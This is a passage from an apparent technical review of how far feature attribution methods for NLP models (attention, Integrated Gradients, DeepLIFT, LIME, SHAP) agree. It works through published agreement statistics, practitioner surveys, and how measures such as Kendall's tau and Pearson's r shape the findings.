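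The spread around these averages is wide. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the mean tau between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.19, presumably over examples. Unrelated rankings of the words in a 19-word sentence would have a mean tau of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.17. The two methods therefore agree hardly better than chance on individual sentences.

A low tau doesn't always mean that the explanations look different. Neely and colleagues show an SST-2 sentence with an average tau of 0.01 across all methods, yet every method except Integrated Gradients highlights the word "technically". In an MNLI example with an average of 0.05, the methods do highlight different words. They also report similar results with Spearman's and Pearson's correlations, so they don't attribute the general pattern to their choice of Kendall's tau.

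Methods from the same family do not always agree either. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both work backwards from the output, but for DistilBERT on SST-2 sentences, Integrated Gradients is much closer to LIME, a perturbation method, than to DeepLIFT. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) measured top-k agreement, the overlap between the k tokens that two methods score highest. LIME agreed best with Partition SHAP, a Shapley-style method that also works by removing tokens, and every pair that included Integrated Gradients or input times gradient was in the group with the least agreement. Earlier work had instead found that gradient-based methods agree more than perturbation methods do.

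### Two approximations of one quantity

The low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is the most surprising result in the table. Both methods approximate Shapley values, so a reader might reasonably expect them to produce similar heatmaps. On DistilBERT their tau is between 0.04 and 0.18, so they put only 52% to 59% of token pairs in the same order.

They can't both be good approximations. Suppose that both have the same exact Shapley ranking as their target, and ignore ties. Whenever the two approximations disagree about a pair of tokens, one of them must disagree with the exact ranking. Writing $G$ for Grad-SHAP, $D$ for Deep-SHAP and $S$ for the exact ranking, this gives

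$$\tau(G,S) + \tau(D,S) \le 1 + \tau(G,D)$$

On MNLI, where the two methods agree best, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1.18, so at least one of them has an average tau of 0.59 or less with the exact Shapley ranking. On SST-2 the limit is 0.52. Both methods could be much worse, since the inequality sets no minimum for the better one.

A small example shows how the gap arises. Take a model with three words, where each $x$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent:

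$$F = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - 2) - x_2\big) + 1.75\,x_3$$

Let all three words be present, and let the only baseline be their absence. With a single baseline, the formula for Grad-SHAP reduces to Integrated Gradients and the formula for Deep-SHAP reduces to DeepLIFT. The scores are:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.75 |
| Grad-SHAP | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.75 |
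| Deep-SHAP | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.75 |

Each row adds up to the model's output of 2.75. Word 1 affects the output only over the last third of the line from the baseline to the input, where the slope is 4, so Grad-SHAP gives it 4/3. Deep-SHAP uses only the total changes. The inner ReLU's output rises by 2 and the outer ReLU passes this on in full, so word 1 gets 2. Grad-SHAP and the exact Shapley value rank word 3 first, while Deep-SHAP ranks word 1 first.

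In a linear model the three rows would be identical. A BiLSTM sentiment classifier may be close enough to linear for the approximations to agree closely, as their tau of 0.81 on SST-2 suggests. DistilBERT has more nonlinear steps at which the approximations can diverge.

Estimation error probably adds to the gap. Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients have a tau of only 0.39 to 0.55 on DistilBERT. If padding was the only baseline for Grad-SHAP, both methods approximate the same integral, and the whole difference between them comes from how they approximate it. Sarpong and Commey recommend comparing each method with a version of itself that uses more computation before treating a disagreement as real. They also recommend checking that the methods explain the same output, score the same units and use the same baseline and definition of absence. Neely and colleagues report no test of approximation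 error, so we can't tell from their table how much of the disagreement comes from noisy estimates and how much from a real difference between the methods.

Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's alternative to rollout, makes the Shapley label look even less informative. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky showed that it is also a Shapley value, but it divides the flow through the attention weights instead of the model's output. In the appendix to *Order in the Court*, its tau with Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP ranges from 0.02 to 0.23 across four datasets. The paper's text gives an average of 0.17, but the values in the appendix average 0.13. Neely and colleagues conclude that low agreement doesn't make any of these methods wrong, but that nobody should treat them as interchangeable.

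### Is attention the outlier?

The tables published by Neely and colleagues allow a version of the 2019 control for each dataset. It compares the mean tau between attention and the five attribution methods with the mean tau among the attribution methods themselves. The five methods form ten pairs, or eight after excluding the two pairs of related methods. Neely and colleagues exclude the same two pairs and report the averages over all datasets, which appear in the last row. The other rows are calculated from their tables.

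| Task | BiLSTM, attention with the five | BiLSTM, among the five | DistilBERT, attention with the five | DistilBERT, among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| IMDb | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Quora | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| All five | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

In the BiLSTM, attention agrees less with the other methods than they agree with one another on four of the five tasks, and the gap is very large on the sentiment tasks. This supports Jain and Wallace's result with a different set of methods. The exception is SNLI, which they also named as the exception in 2019.

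In DistilBERT, attention agrees with the attribution methods at least as well as they agree with one another on every task, and more than twice as well on Quora. Attention is no longer the outlier it was in the BiLSTM because the attribution methods now agree much less with one another. Their overall average agreement falls from 0.43 in the BiLSTM to 0.11 in DistilBERT, while attention's average agreement with them barely changes, from 0.18 to 0.17.

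This calculation double-counts Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT because it also includes their SHAP versions, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Removing those versions leaves four distinct rankings: attention, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Each ranking's mean tau with the other three shows how isolated it is.

| Task, model | Attention | LIME | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
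| SST-2, BiLSTM | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| IMDb, BiLSTM | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| MNLI, BiLSTM | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Quora, BiLSTM | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| MNLI, DistilBERT | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Quora, DistilBERT | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
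| SNLI, DistilBERT | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The answer is the same, although attention is no longer so isolated on the BiLSTM's MNLI model, where only a narrow gap separates it from LIME. On DistilBERT, attention has the highest average agreement on every task except SST-2. LIME has the lowest average on IMDb and SNLI, DeepLIFT on SST-2, and Integrated Gradients on MNLI and Quora, often by a hundredth or less, so no single method explains the disagreement across datasets.

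Attention's relatively high average agreement in DistilBERT is weak evidence in its favour. Its highest tau there, 0.23, means agreement on the order of about 62% of token pairs. Methods can also agree for reasons unrelated to how the model uses the tokens, for example by giving similar scores to punctuation.

The BiLSTM results have their own weakness, because these models hardly need attention. The BiLSTM's accuracy on MNLI is 65.9% with equal attention weights for all tokens and 66.7% with learned weights. On IMDb, it is 87.4% with equal weights and 87.2% with learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter had discarded datasets for this reason. DistilBERT's accuracy on MNLI, by contrast, is 59.9% with equal weights and 77.9% with learned ones. So attention looks most isolated in models that can do without it. SNLI is an exception, because the BiLSTM can do without attention there too, but attention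 isn't isolated.

### How far the comparison carries

The comparison between the BiLSTM and DistilBERT changes both the model and the attention score, which is raw weights for the BiLSTM and rollout for DistilBERT. Using rollout instead of raw weights made a large difference in Abnar and Zuidema's verb-number model, so raw attention might still be an outlier in DistilBERT.

Averaging the values in Neely and colleagues' appendix gives a tau between attention flow and the five attribution methods of 0.12 on SST-2, 0.16 on MNLI, 0.12 on Quora and 0.13 on SNLI. These values are higher than the agreement among the attribution methods on every task except MNLI, where flow is slightly lower. Neely and colleagues left out IMDb because flow takes too long to compute on long texts. The result therefore doesn't depend on rollout alone, but flow also combines attention across layers, so it doesn't settle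 the question about raw weights. For raw weights, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports weak and inconsistent correlations with Shapley interaction values, which score tokens jointly instead of one by one, though this was a preliminary look at selected sentences.

Rollout is also at a disadvantage when compared with a method that explains a particular class. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compared each method's token rankings for two different classes. The average tau was close to 1 for rollout and raw attention, but below 0.05 for several methods that use gradients or activations. If a method's rankings for two classes are unrelated, no single ranking can have an average tau much above 0.5 with both, by the same inequality as above, so some of the disagreement between rollout and such methods is unavoidable.

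The BiLSTM's high agreement among attribution methods may not be stable either. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) used a similar BiLSTM and found a tau between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT of 0.28 on IMDb and 0.35 on SST-2, where Neely and colleagues had found 0.73 and 0.87. Unlike Neely and colleagues, they started from different word embeddings, trained for 5 epochs instead of up to 40, shortened long reviews to 200 tokens instead of dropping them, and explained the whole test set. They didn't test which of these differences mattered.

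They also left out attention, so we can't tell from their data whether it would still be the outlier. If attention had stayed at the 0.22 that Neely and colleagues measured on IMDb, the gap would have shrunk from 0.44 to about 0.06. On SST-2 the gap would have remained near 0.2. So the clearest cases against attention in the BiLSTM depend partly on how the network was trained.

Agreement was also low in other measurements on transformers. Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller (2021) repeated one comparison with BERT in *Thermostat*, a public collection of precomputed explanations. The tau between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.10 on MNLI and 0.03 on IMDb, compared with Neely and colleagues' 0.18 and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Tau was higher on MNLI in both studies, but the sizes are hard to compare because Feldhus and colleagues joined all the texts of a dataset into one list before computing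 it. Most of their token pairs therefore come from different texts, while Neely and colleagues compared tokens only within the same input. Feldhus and colleagues also warn that LIME's results can change with its settings, such as the number of samples.

Newer experiments on different models have found higher agreement, though they measure different things. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into a larger set of mostly inactive features. A small classifier uses those 116 features to predict SST-2 sentiment. The scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method have pairwise Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. These scores are for internal features, so they don't show that the methods would agree about the words of a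 sentence.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) finds close agreement between gradients and blank-out in ten causal transformers, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. It averages the influence of each position over many texts and measures the distance between the resulting profiles, where 0 means they are identical. Gradients and blank-out are 0.06 apart on average, while standard rollout is 0.63 from blank-out. Abnar and Zuidema had already noted that rollout needs a correction in causal models, because it favours the first tokens, which every later position can attend to. Adapting the share given to the residual connection, instead of fixing it at one half, reduces rollout's distance from blank-out to 0.10, so much of the mismatch came from how rollout combines the weights. But two methods can both rank early positions highest on average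 and still rank the words of a particular sentence differently, so these profiles don't contradict the low correlations that Neely and colleagues found for individual inputs.

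## How common is disagreement between explanations, and what do practitioners do about it?

The experiments on BiLSTMs and DistilBERT show that attribution methods can rank the same words very differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked data scientists whether they notice such disagreements at work and how they choose between the results. They used the answers to define six metrics of disagreement, which they applied to tables, text and images. A revised version of the paper appeared in a journal in 2024. Researchers now use the term "explanation disagreement problem" for cases where different methods explain the same prediction differently and nothing shows which to trust.

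### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for half an hour each. All of them used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into disagreement between methods. The 84% is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how many predictions are affected. The interviewees were also heavy users, who have more chances to see two methods differ than someone who runs SHAP once.

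The interviewees described four kinds of disagreement:

- The methods pick different top features (21 of 25). Most people look at the top five to ten.
- The methods give a feature opposite signs (19 of 25). One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one with bankruptcy counting towards the denial and one with it counting against.
- The methods put the top features in a different order (18 of 25).
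- The methods reverse two features of particular interest, such as salary and credit score (16 of 25).

Almost none of the 25 practitioners cared about differences in the scores themselves. All but one thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values.

### Six metrics

Four of the metrics compare the $k$ features with the largest scores, ignoring sign when choosing them. The simplest is feature agreement, the same quantity as top-k agreement:

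$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\,\text{top}(E_a, k) \cap \text{top}(E_b, k)\,|}{k}$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are two explanations of one prediction. The other two metrics use a set of features $F$ that the user selects, which can be all of them. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order:

$$\text{PairwiseRankAgreement} = \frac{C}{n(n-1)/2}$$

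Here $n$ is the number of features in $F$, and $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order, as in the formula for Kendall's tau. Without ties, the metric is tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose that two methods give these invented scores to the words of a negative film review:

| Word | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| felt | 0.15 | 2 | 0.08 | 3 |
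| film | −0.10 | 3 | 0.12 | 2 |
| the | 0.02 | 4 | 0.01 | 4 |

With $k = 3$ for the first four metrics, and all four words for the last two, the results are:

| Metric | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both methods pick | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both pick and put in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both pick and give the same sign | 0.67 |
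| Signed rank agreement | Share that match in position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over the selected features | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.83 |

Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.50 or any of the other metrics is below 0.75. By that rule, the two explanations above disagree on three metrics and agree on the other three. Attention weights have no sign, so the two metrics that use signs would mean little for them.

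Sarpong and Commey say that Krishna and colleagues' experiments found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. Krishna and colleagues report no such overall median, though their 0.50 cut-off is easy to mistake for a result.

### Results on text, tables and images

The experiments used six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They did not include attention. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to altered inputs, much as LIME does. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly perturbed copies of the input.

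For sampling-based methods, Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work recommends. Noisy estimates are therefore a less likely cause of disagreement in their results than in Neely and colleagues' DistilBERT results.

For text, they trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, to sort sentences from AG News into four categories, which it did with 90.67% accuracy. The LSTM had no attention layer, so there were no attention weights to compare. They set $k$ to 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence, and averaged each metric over 7,600 test sentences.

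Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues interpret this as disagreement on more than 90% of the top features, but two methods can choose mostly the same words and still have low rank agreement, because a word counts only if both methods give it the same rank. If one method's list of 11 words is the same as another's except for a new word at the top that pushes the rest down one place, the lists share 10 words and have a rank agreement of 0. Feature agreement, which ignores order, reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient times input, or between six and seven shared words out of 11. In a 44-word sentence, two unrelated rankings would average 0.25 for feature agreement and about 0.02 for rank agreement.

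Gradient-based methods agreed more with one another than with the perturbation methods. The average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273 for LIME and 0.113 for KernelSHAP. These correlations show severe disagreement even without the strict metrics. The disagreement occurred in a small recurrent network, the kind of model on which Neely and colleagues had found some of their highest agreement.

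The tabular data came from COMPAS, which has seven features for each criminal defendant and a risk score to predict, and German Credit, which has 20 features for each loan applicant. Agreement was generally higher than on text, but partly because there were few features. On COMPAS, $k$ was 5 out of 7, so any two lists must share at least three features, and two random lists have an average feature agreement of 0.71, just below the 0.75 cut-off. Rank correlation avoids this problem, and it varied widely. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative correlation on several defendants, meaning that one method's ranking was partly the reverse of the other's.

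The methods also formed two clear groups on COMPAS. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different groups did not agree well. On AG News, the plain gradient and gradient times input agreed relatively well, so a user can't assume that two methods that agree on one kind of data will agree on another.

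Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because more features can be ranked in more ways. Their follow-up supports this only partly. They added one dataset with 54 features and another with 128, and overall disagreement did not change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower correlations with the other methods on the dataset with 128 features.

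Disagreement also varied with the type of model. On both COMPAS and German Credit, it was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression. This fits the drop in agreement from the BiLSTM to DistilBERT, although the logistic regression and small neural network are much simpler than either.

For images, they used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored super-pixels, which are whole regions of a picture, and agreed closely:

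| Metric | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |

The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels and hardly agreed. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units explains the contrast with the methods that scored regions, which is plausible, since a photograph has a few regions but many thousands of pixels. But they compared one pair of methods on regions and other pairs on pixels, so the difference could also be due to the methods.

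### How people choose

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network, shown as bars for all seven features, and had to assume that the model had correctly predicted a high risk.

In 68% of responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The figure is not an estimate of how often methods disagree in general, because the examples were not a random sample. The main text says that Krishna and colleagues selected examples with high disagreement, but an appendix says that they chose the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods. As a general estimate, 68% is probably too high if the main text is right and too low if the appendix is.

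Participants who saw any disagreement could choose one of the explanations or answer "it depends". They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They chose KernelSHAP most often, in 66.7% of disagreements, and chose gradient times input in 7.0%. The preference for KernelSHAP was stronger among participants from companies (80%) than among those from universities (60%).

Most of the practitioners' reasons for choosing a method had little to do with the model. Of these reasons, 33% concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper appeared. Another 32% were that one explanation intuitively looked more sensible, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data, often with no other argument. Among the reasons for choosing KernelSHAP, 25% were that it was more familiar.

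Participants could not tell from what they were shown which explanation was faithful, so the study measures what people do without that information. Choosing by intuition means choosing the explanation that seems most plausible, even if it is unfaithful. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. If the network did rely on those features, a user who preferred the more reasonable-looking explanation would reject the one that revealed the problem.

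The best-known figure from the paper, 86%, comes from a later question about participants' own work. Twenty of the 25 had used explanation methods before, 19 of those answered, and 14 said they encountered disagreement. Of the five who didn't, three said they had not really paid attention to the issue. The 14 described how they resolved disagreements:

| Approach | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| A personal rule, such as a favourite method or the best-documented software | 50% | 7 |
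| No clear way of resolving it | 36% | 5 |
| Another metric, such as one that measures faithfulness | 14% | 2 |

The 86% combines the first two rows, which account for 12 of the 14 people. The 14 were not a random sample of practitioners, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 96%. The result supports the claim that many practitioners have no principled way to choose, but the sample is too small to estimate how many. Only 6 of the 19 worked with text, while 16 worked with tables.

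The two people who would use another metric to settle a disagreement between explanations may not get a clear answer. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares such metrics on tabular classification and finds that they also disagree with one another, so a user would then have to choose a metric.

More recent interviews suggest that explanation methods do not serve natural language processing practitioners much better. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) asked 15 experts from industry and academia which methods they had used in their projects. Perturbation and gradient-based methods were the most common, with 6 of the 15 using gradients. Attention was among the less common answers. Of the 15 experts, 4 said the methods they used met their goals.

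### Other fields and newer models

Researchers have also studied disagreement outside the datasets that Krishna and colleagues used. Roy, Laberge and colleagues (2022), in *Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?*, examined disagreements between explanations in software defect prediction, where a model estimates which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods that trace a language model's output to examples in its training data instead of tokens in its input. It finds high agreement among methods that define similarity in the same general way, for example by gradients or by shared words, but not between methods that define it differently.

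Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, designed a test in which no token should matter. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. The models had nothing to learn and performed at chance level, so an unbiased method should rank each position first about equally often over a thousand test sequences.

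The six attribution methods, which did not include attention, did not behave this way. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token, while Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Two methods with different biases like these will disagree even when there is nothing in the model's behaviour to explain.

Kamp and colleagues also measured how much each method's choices differed from those of the other methods and from an unbiased pattern. The most divergent method was also the most biased, both on the artificial data and on a real task of detecting causal statements. This gives some support to the reasoning behind the 2019 control, that the outlier among several methods is more likely to be at fault. The support is limited because part of the measured bias may come from the models. Random initial weights or pre-training can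 give a network a real preference for a position or a punctuation mark, which a faithful method would reflect.

There is much less evidence for current large language models. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that applies attention, gradient, perturbation and Shapley-style methods to the same prompts on one of these models and reports how well each pair agrees. Some recent papers compare several of these methods, but on other kinds of model. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) includes Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and SHAP, but despite its title it explains a sentiment classifier that relies on a [CLS] token, and it uses SHAP mainly for qualitative analysis. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applies SHAP, LIME, occlusion, input times gradient and a method that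 multiplies attention weights by their gradients to a descendant of BERT. The last method is not a pure attention-based explanation, because the gradient adds information about the predicted class.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own method with gradient, LIME and occlusion methods, among others, on six large language models. It aims to find which scores best reflect the model's behaviour, so it compares the methods by faithfulness rather than by their agreement with one another.

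The closest match to the 2019 test is in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026). It compares Integrated Gradients with the effects of ablation (removing or altering tokens) on two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A detailed check on 10 randomly chosen responses found a lower correlation when it included every token. The paper suggests that this is because most tokens have low scores, so noise affects the result more. Jain and Wallace had the same worry about irrelevant words in 2019. Ten responses are too few to establish how well the two methods agree in general, and the comparison leaves out attention.

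Large language models can also explain themselves in words, which gives users another explanation to reconcile with the rest. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) gave such models tabular financial data, asked them in which direction each feature had affected the prediction, and compared their answers with the signs of SHAP values. For Gemma-2-9B, the two agreed 50.0% of the time on average, and 57.2% when the model also had to give reasons. Guessing between the two directions would achieve about 50%. The paper attributes the mismatch to the models' answers, which it suggests may follow the everyday meaning of the feature names, but low agreement alone can't show that SHAP is the more faithful of the two.

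*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) includes attention but compares models instead of methods. It tests whether an explanation computed on an open model can stand in for one on a closed model, whose internals are unavailable. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it removed one sentence at a time and scored how well the effects matched between pairs of models. The median score was 0.451. When it removed single words instead, the score fell to 0.168, while the match between the models' attention, averaged or combined by rollout, stayed mostly unchanged.

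The fall from 0.451 to 0.168 is better evidence about unit size than the image results are, because the method of removal stayed the same. The models largely agreed on how strongly a removal disturbed their internal state, but not on whether the disturbance pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no". Different models may also rely on different words, so a low score here doesn't mean that leave-one-out importance is wrong about either model. Similarly, the stability of attention across models doesn't show that it identifies the words that determine their answers.

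## How much of the disagreement comes from the way agreement is measured?

Two methods can single out the same word as decisive and still have a negative Kendall's tau. Jukić and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores for a seven-word film review:

| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| old | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Japanese | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| movie | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Rashomon | 0.05 | 0.02 |
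| is | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| great | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Both methods give "great" more than ten times the score of any other word, and they put the other six words in opposite orders. Seven words make 21 pairs. The two rankings agree on the six pairs that include "great" and disagree on the remaining 15, so

$$\tau = \frac{6 - 15}{21} = -0.43$$

Pearson's $r$ for the same scores is 0.99. "Great" is far above the average in both columns and the other words are slightly below it, so differences of a few hundredths among them have little effect on $r$. Jukić and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore use $r$, as Mohankumar and colleagues had done when they compared attention with Integrated Gradients.

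They then computed both coefficients for a BiLSTM and for DistilBERT on four tasks: SST, IMDb, SUBJ (separating subjective from objective sentences about films) and TREC (sorting questions by type). The table shows the agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The column "$r$ expected from tau" is an added calculation.

| Model, task | Tau | $r$ expected from tau | $r$ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
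| BiLSTM, SUBJ | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| BiLSTM, TREC | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Pearson's $r$ is higher than tau in every row. Jukić and colleagues take this as a sign that small differences between unimportant words had pulled tau down. But tau and $r$ are also on different scales. When two sets of scores have a joint normal distribution, the coefficients are related by

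$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi \tau}{2}\right)$$

so a tau of 0.35 and an $r$ of 0.52 describe the same strength of relationship. Attribution scores are not normally distributed, which makes the conversion rough, but it accounts for about half of the rise or more in every row. On the BiLSTM's SST model it accounts for nearly all of it. The clearest exception is the BiLSTM on IMDb, where $r$ is 0.17 higher than the conversion predicts. IMDb reviews are long, so they contain many unimportant words whose order can lower tau.

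Averages over all six pairs of methods show the same contrast between the models. For the BiLSTM, tau is between 0.37 and 0.52 and $r$ between 0.52 and 0.72. For DistilBERT, tau is between 0.15 and 0.18 and $r$ between 0.28 and 0.36. The two pairs of related methods raise these averages. In the BiLSTM, for example, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1.00.

### One large score can hide the rest

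The seven-word example also shows a weakness of Pearson's $r$. Without "great", the correlation between the two methods is −1, so the 0.99 depends entirely on one word. That isn't a problem if the other six words really are unimportant, but the coefficient can't show whether they are. Suppose two methods give the full stop of a 20-token sentence a score of 1, and give the other 19 tokens unrelated scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Pearson's $r$ will be about 0.83, even though the methods agree only on the full stop.

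Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found a similar problem with another measure based on the size of the scores. They ran SHAP several times on the same model and input, using tabular data about loans, income and diabetes. The straight-line distance between two lists of scores could be small even when the runs had different top features. For one confident prediction that an applicant was a bad credit risk, two runs shared none of their top three features. A measure that is insensitive to small differences in score won't detect such changes when the leading features have similar scores.

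Pearson's $r$ also penalises attention for how the softmax spaces its weights. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each word's score, so equal steps in the score become increasingly large steps in the weight. If attention gives four words weights of 0.01, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.80, and another method scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rankings are identical but $r$ is 0.86. Rank correlations avoid this problem. Partly for this reason, *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) prefers Spearman's correlation when users see a ranked list of features, though it notes that no measure is generally accepted.

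Cosine similarity can be even more misleading than Pearson's $r$. It is the sum of the pairwise products of two sets of scores, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it doesn't subtract the averages first. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2021) studied an image classifier with channel attention, which multiplies each feature map by a learned weight. It used cosine similarity and Kendall's tau to compare these weights with the importance scores of two gradient-based methods on 10,000 test images. For most images, tau was about 0.05, but cosine similarity was above 0.7.

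Ye and colleagues interpret both results as weak consistency, rather than as a sign that tau had concealed strong agreement. This is reasonable, because two sets of positive numbers always have a positive cosine similarity. If the scores are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, the average similarity is about 0.75. For unrelated scores that are as often negative as positive, the average is 0, and with many features almost every pair has a similarity close to 0. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) rejects cosine similarity for high-dimensional data for that reason. A cosine similarity of 0.7 can therefore mean strong agreement for signed scores but no agreement for attention weights and absolute gradients.

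### Noise among unimportant words

Jain and Wallace's first reply to the worry about unimportant words was that such noise should lower every correlation alike. This covers only noise that affects attention, gradients and leave-one-out equally. Attention may also have noise of its own, and the way it is trained gives some reason to expect this. During training, the size of the adjustment to a word's attention score $s_t$ depends on

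$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial s_t} = \sigma'(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)\; \alpha_t \; \theta \cdot (h_t - h_\alpha)$$

This derivative contains the attention weight $\alpha_t$ as a factor. Other things being equal, a word with a weight of 0.001 receives a training signal 700 times weaker than one with a weight of 0.70. Once a word's weight is close to zero, training does little to determine whether it ranks 30th or 130th. Gradients and leave-one-out may still agree on the order of such words, because both measure how the trained network uses each one.

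Jain and Wallace's second reply was that attention in the averaging encoder correlates much better with leave-one-out, although it too has many unimportant words to rank. But this comparison has a built-in advantage. When the encoder processes each word separately, deleting word $t$ changes the weighted sum by

$$h_\alpha^{(-t)} - h_\alpha = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}\,(h_\alpha - h_t)$$

The leave-one-out score therefore depends directly on $\alpha_t$, so any arbitrary order among the small weights also affects the order of the scores. In a BiLSTM, deleting a word also changes the hidden states of the other words, which weakens the link between weight and score. The small weights could therefore be noisy in both models, even though the correlation is higher for the averaging encoder.

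The length of the documents provides another check. Suppose that attention and gradients rank the top $k$ of $n$ words identically and the rest at random. The average tau is then

$$\tau = \frac{k(2n - k - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

For $k = 5$, the formula gives the following values at the average document length in five of Jain and Wallace's datasets:

| Task | Mean tokens | Tau if only the top five match | Tau measured, attention and gradients |
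|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.47 | 0.40 / 0.38 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.26 | 0.42 / 0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
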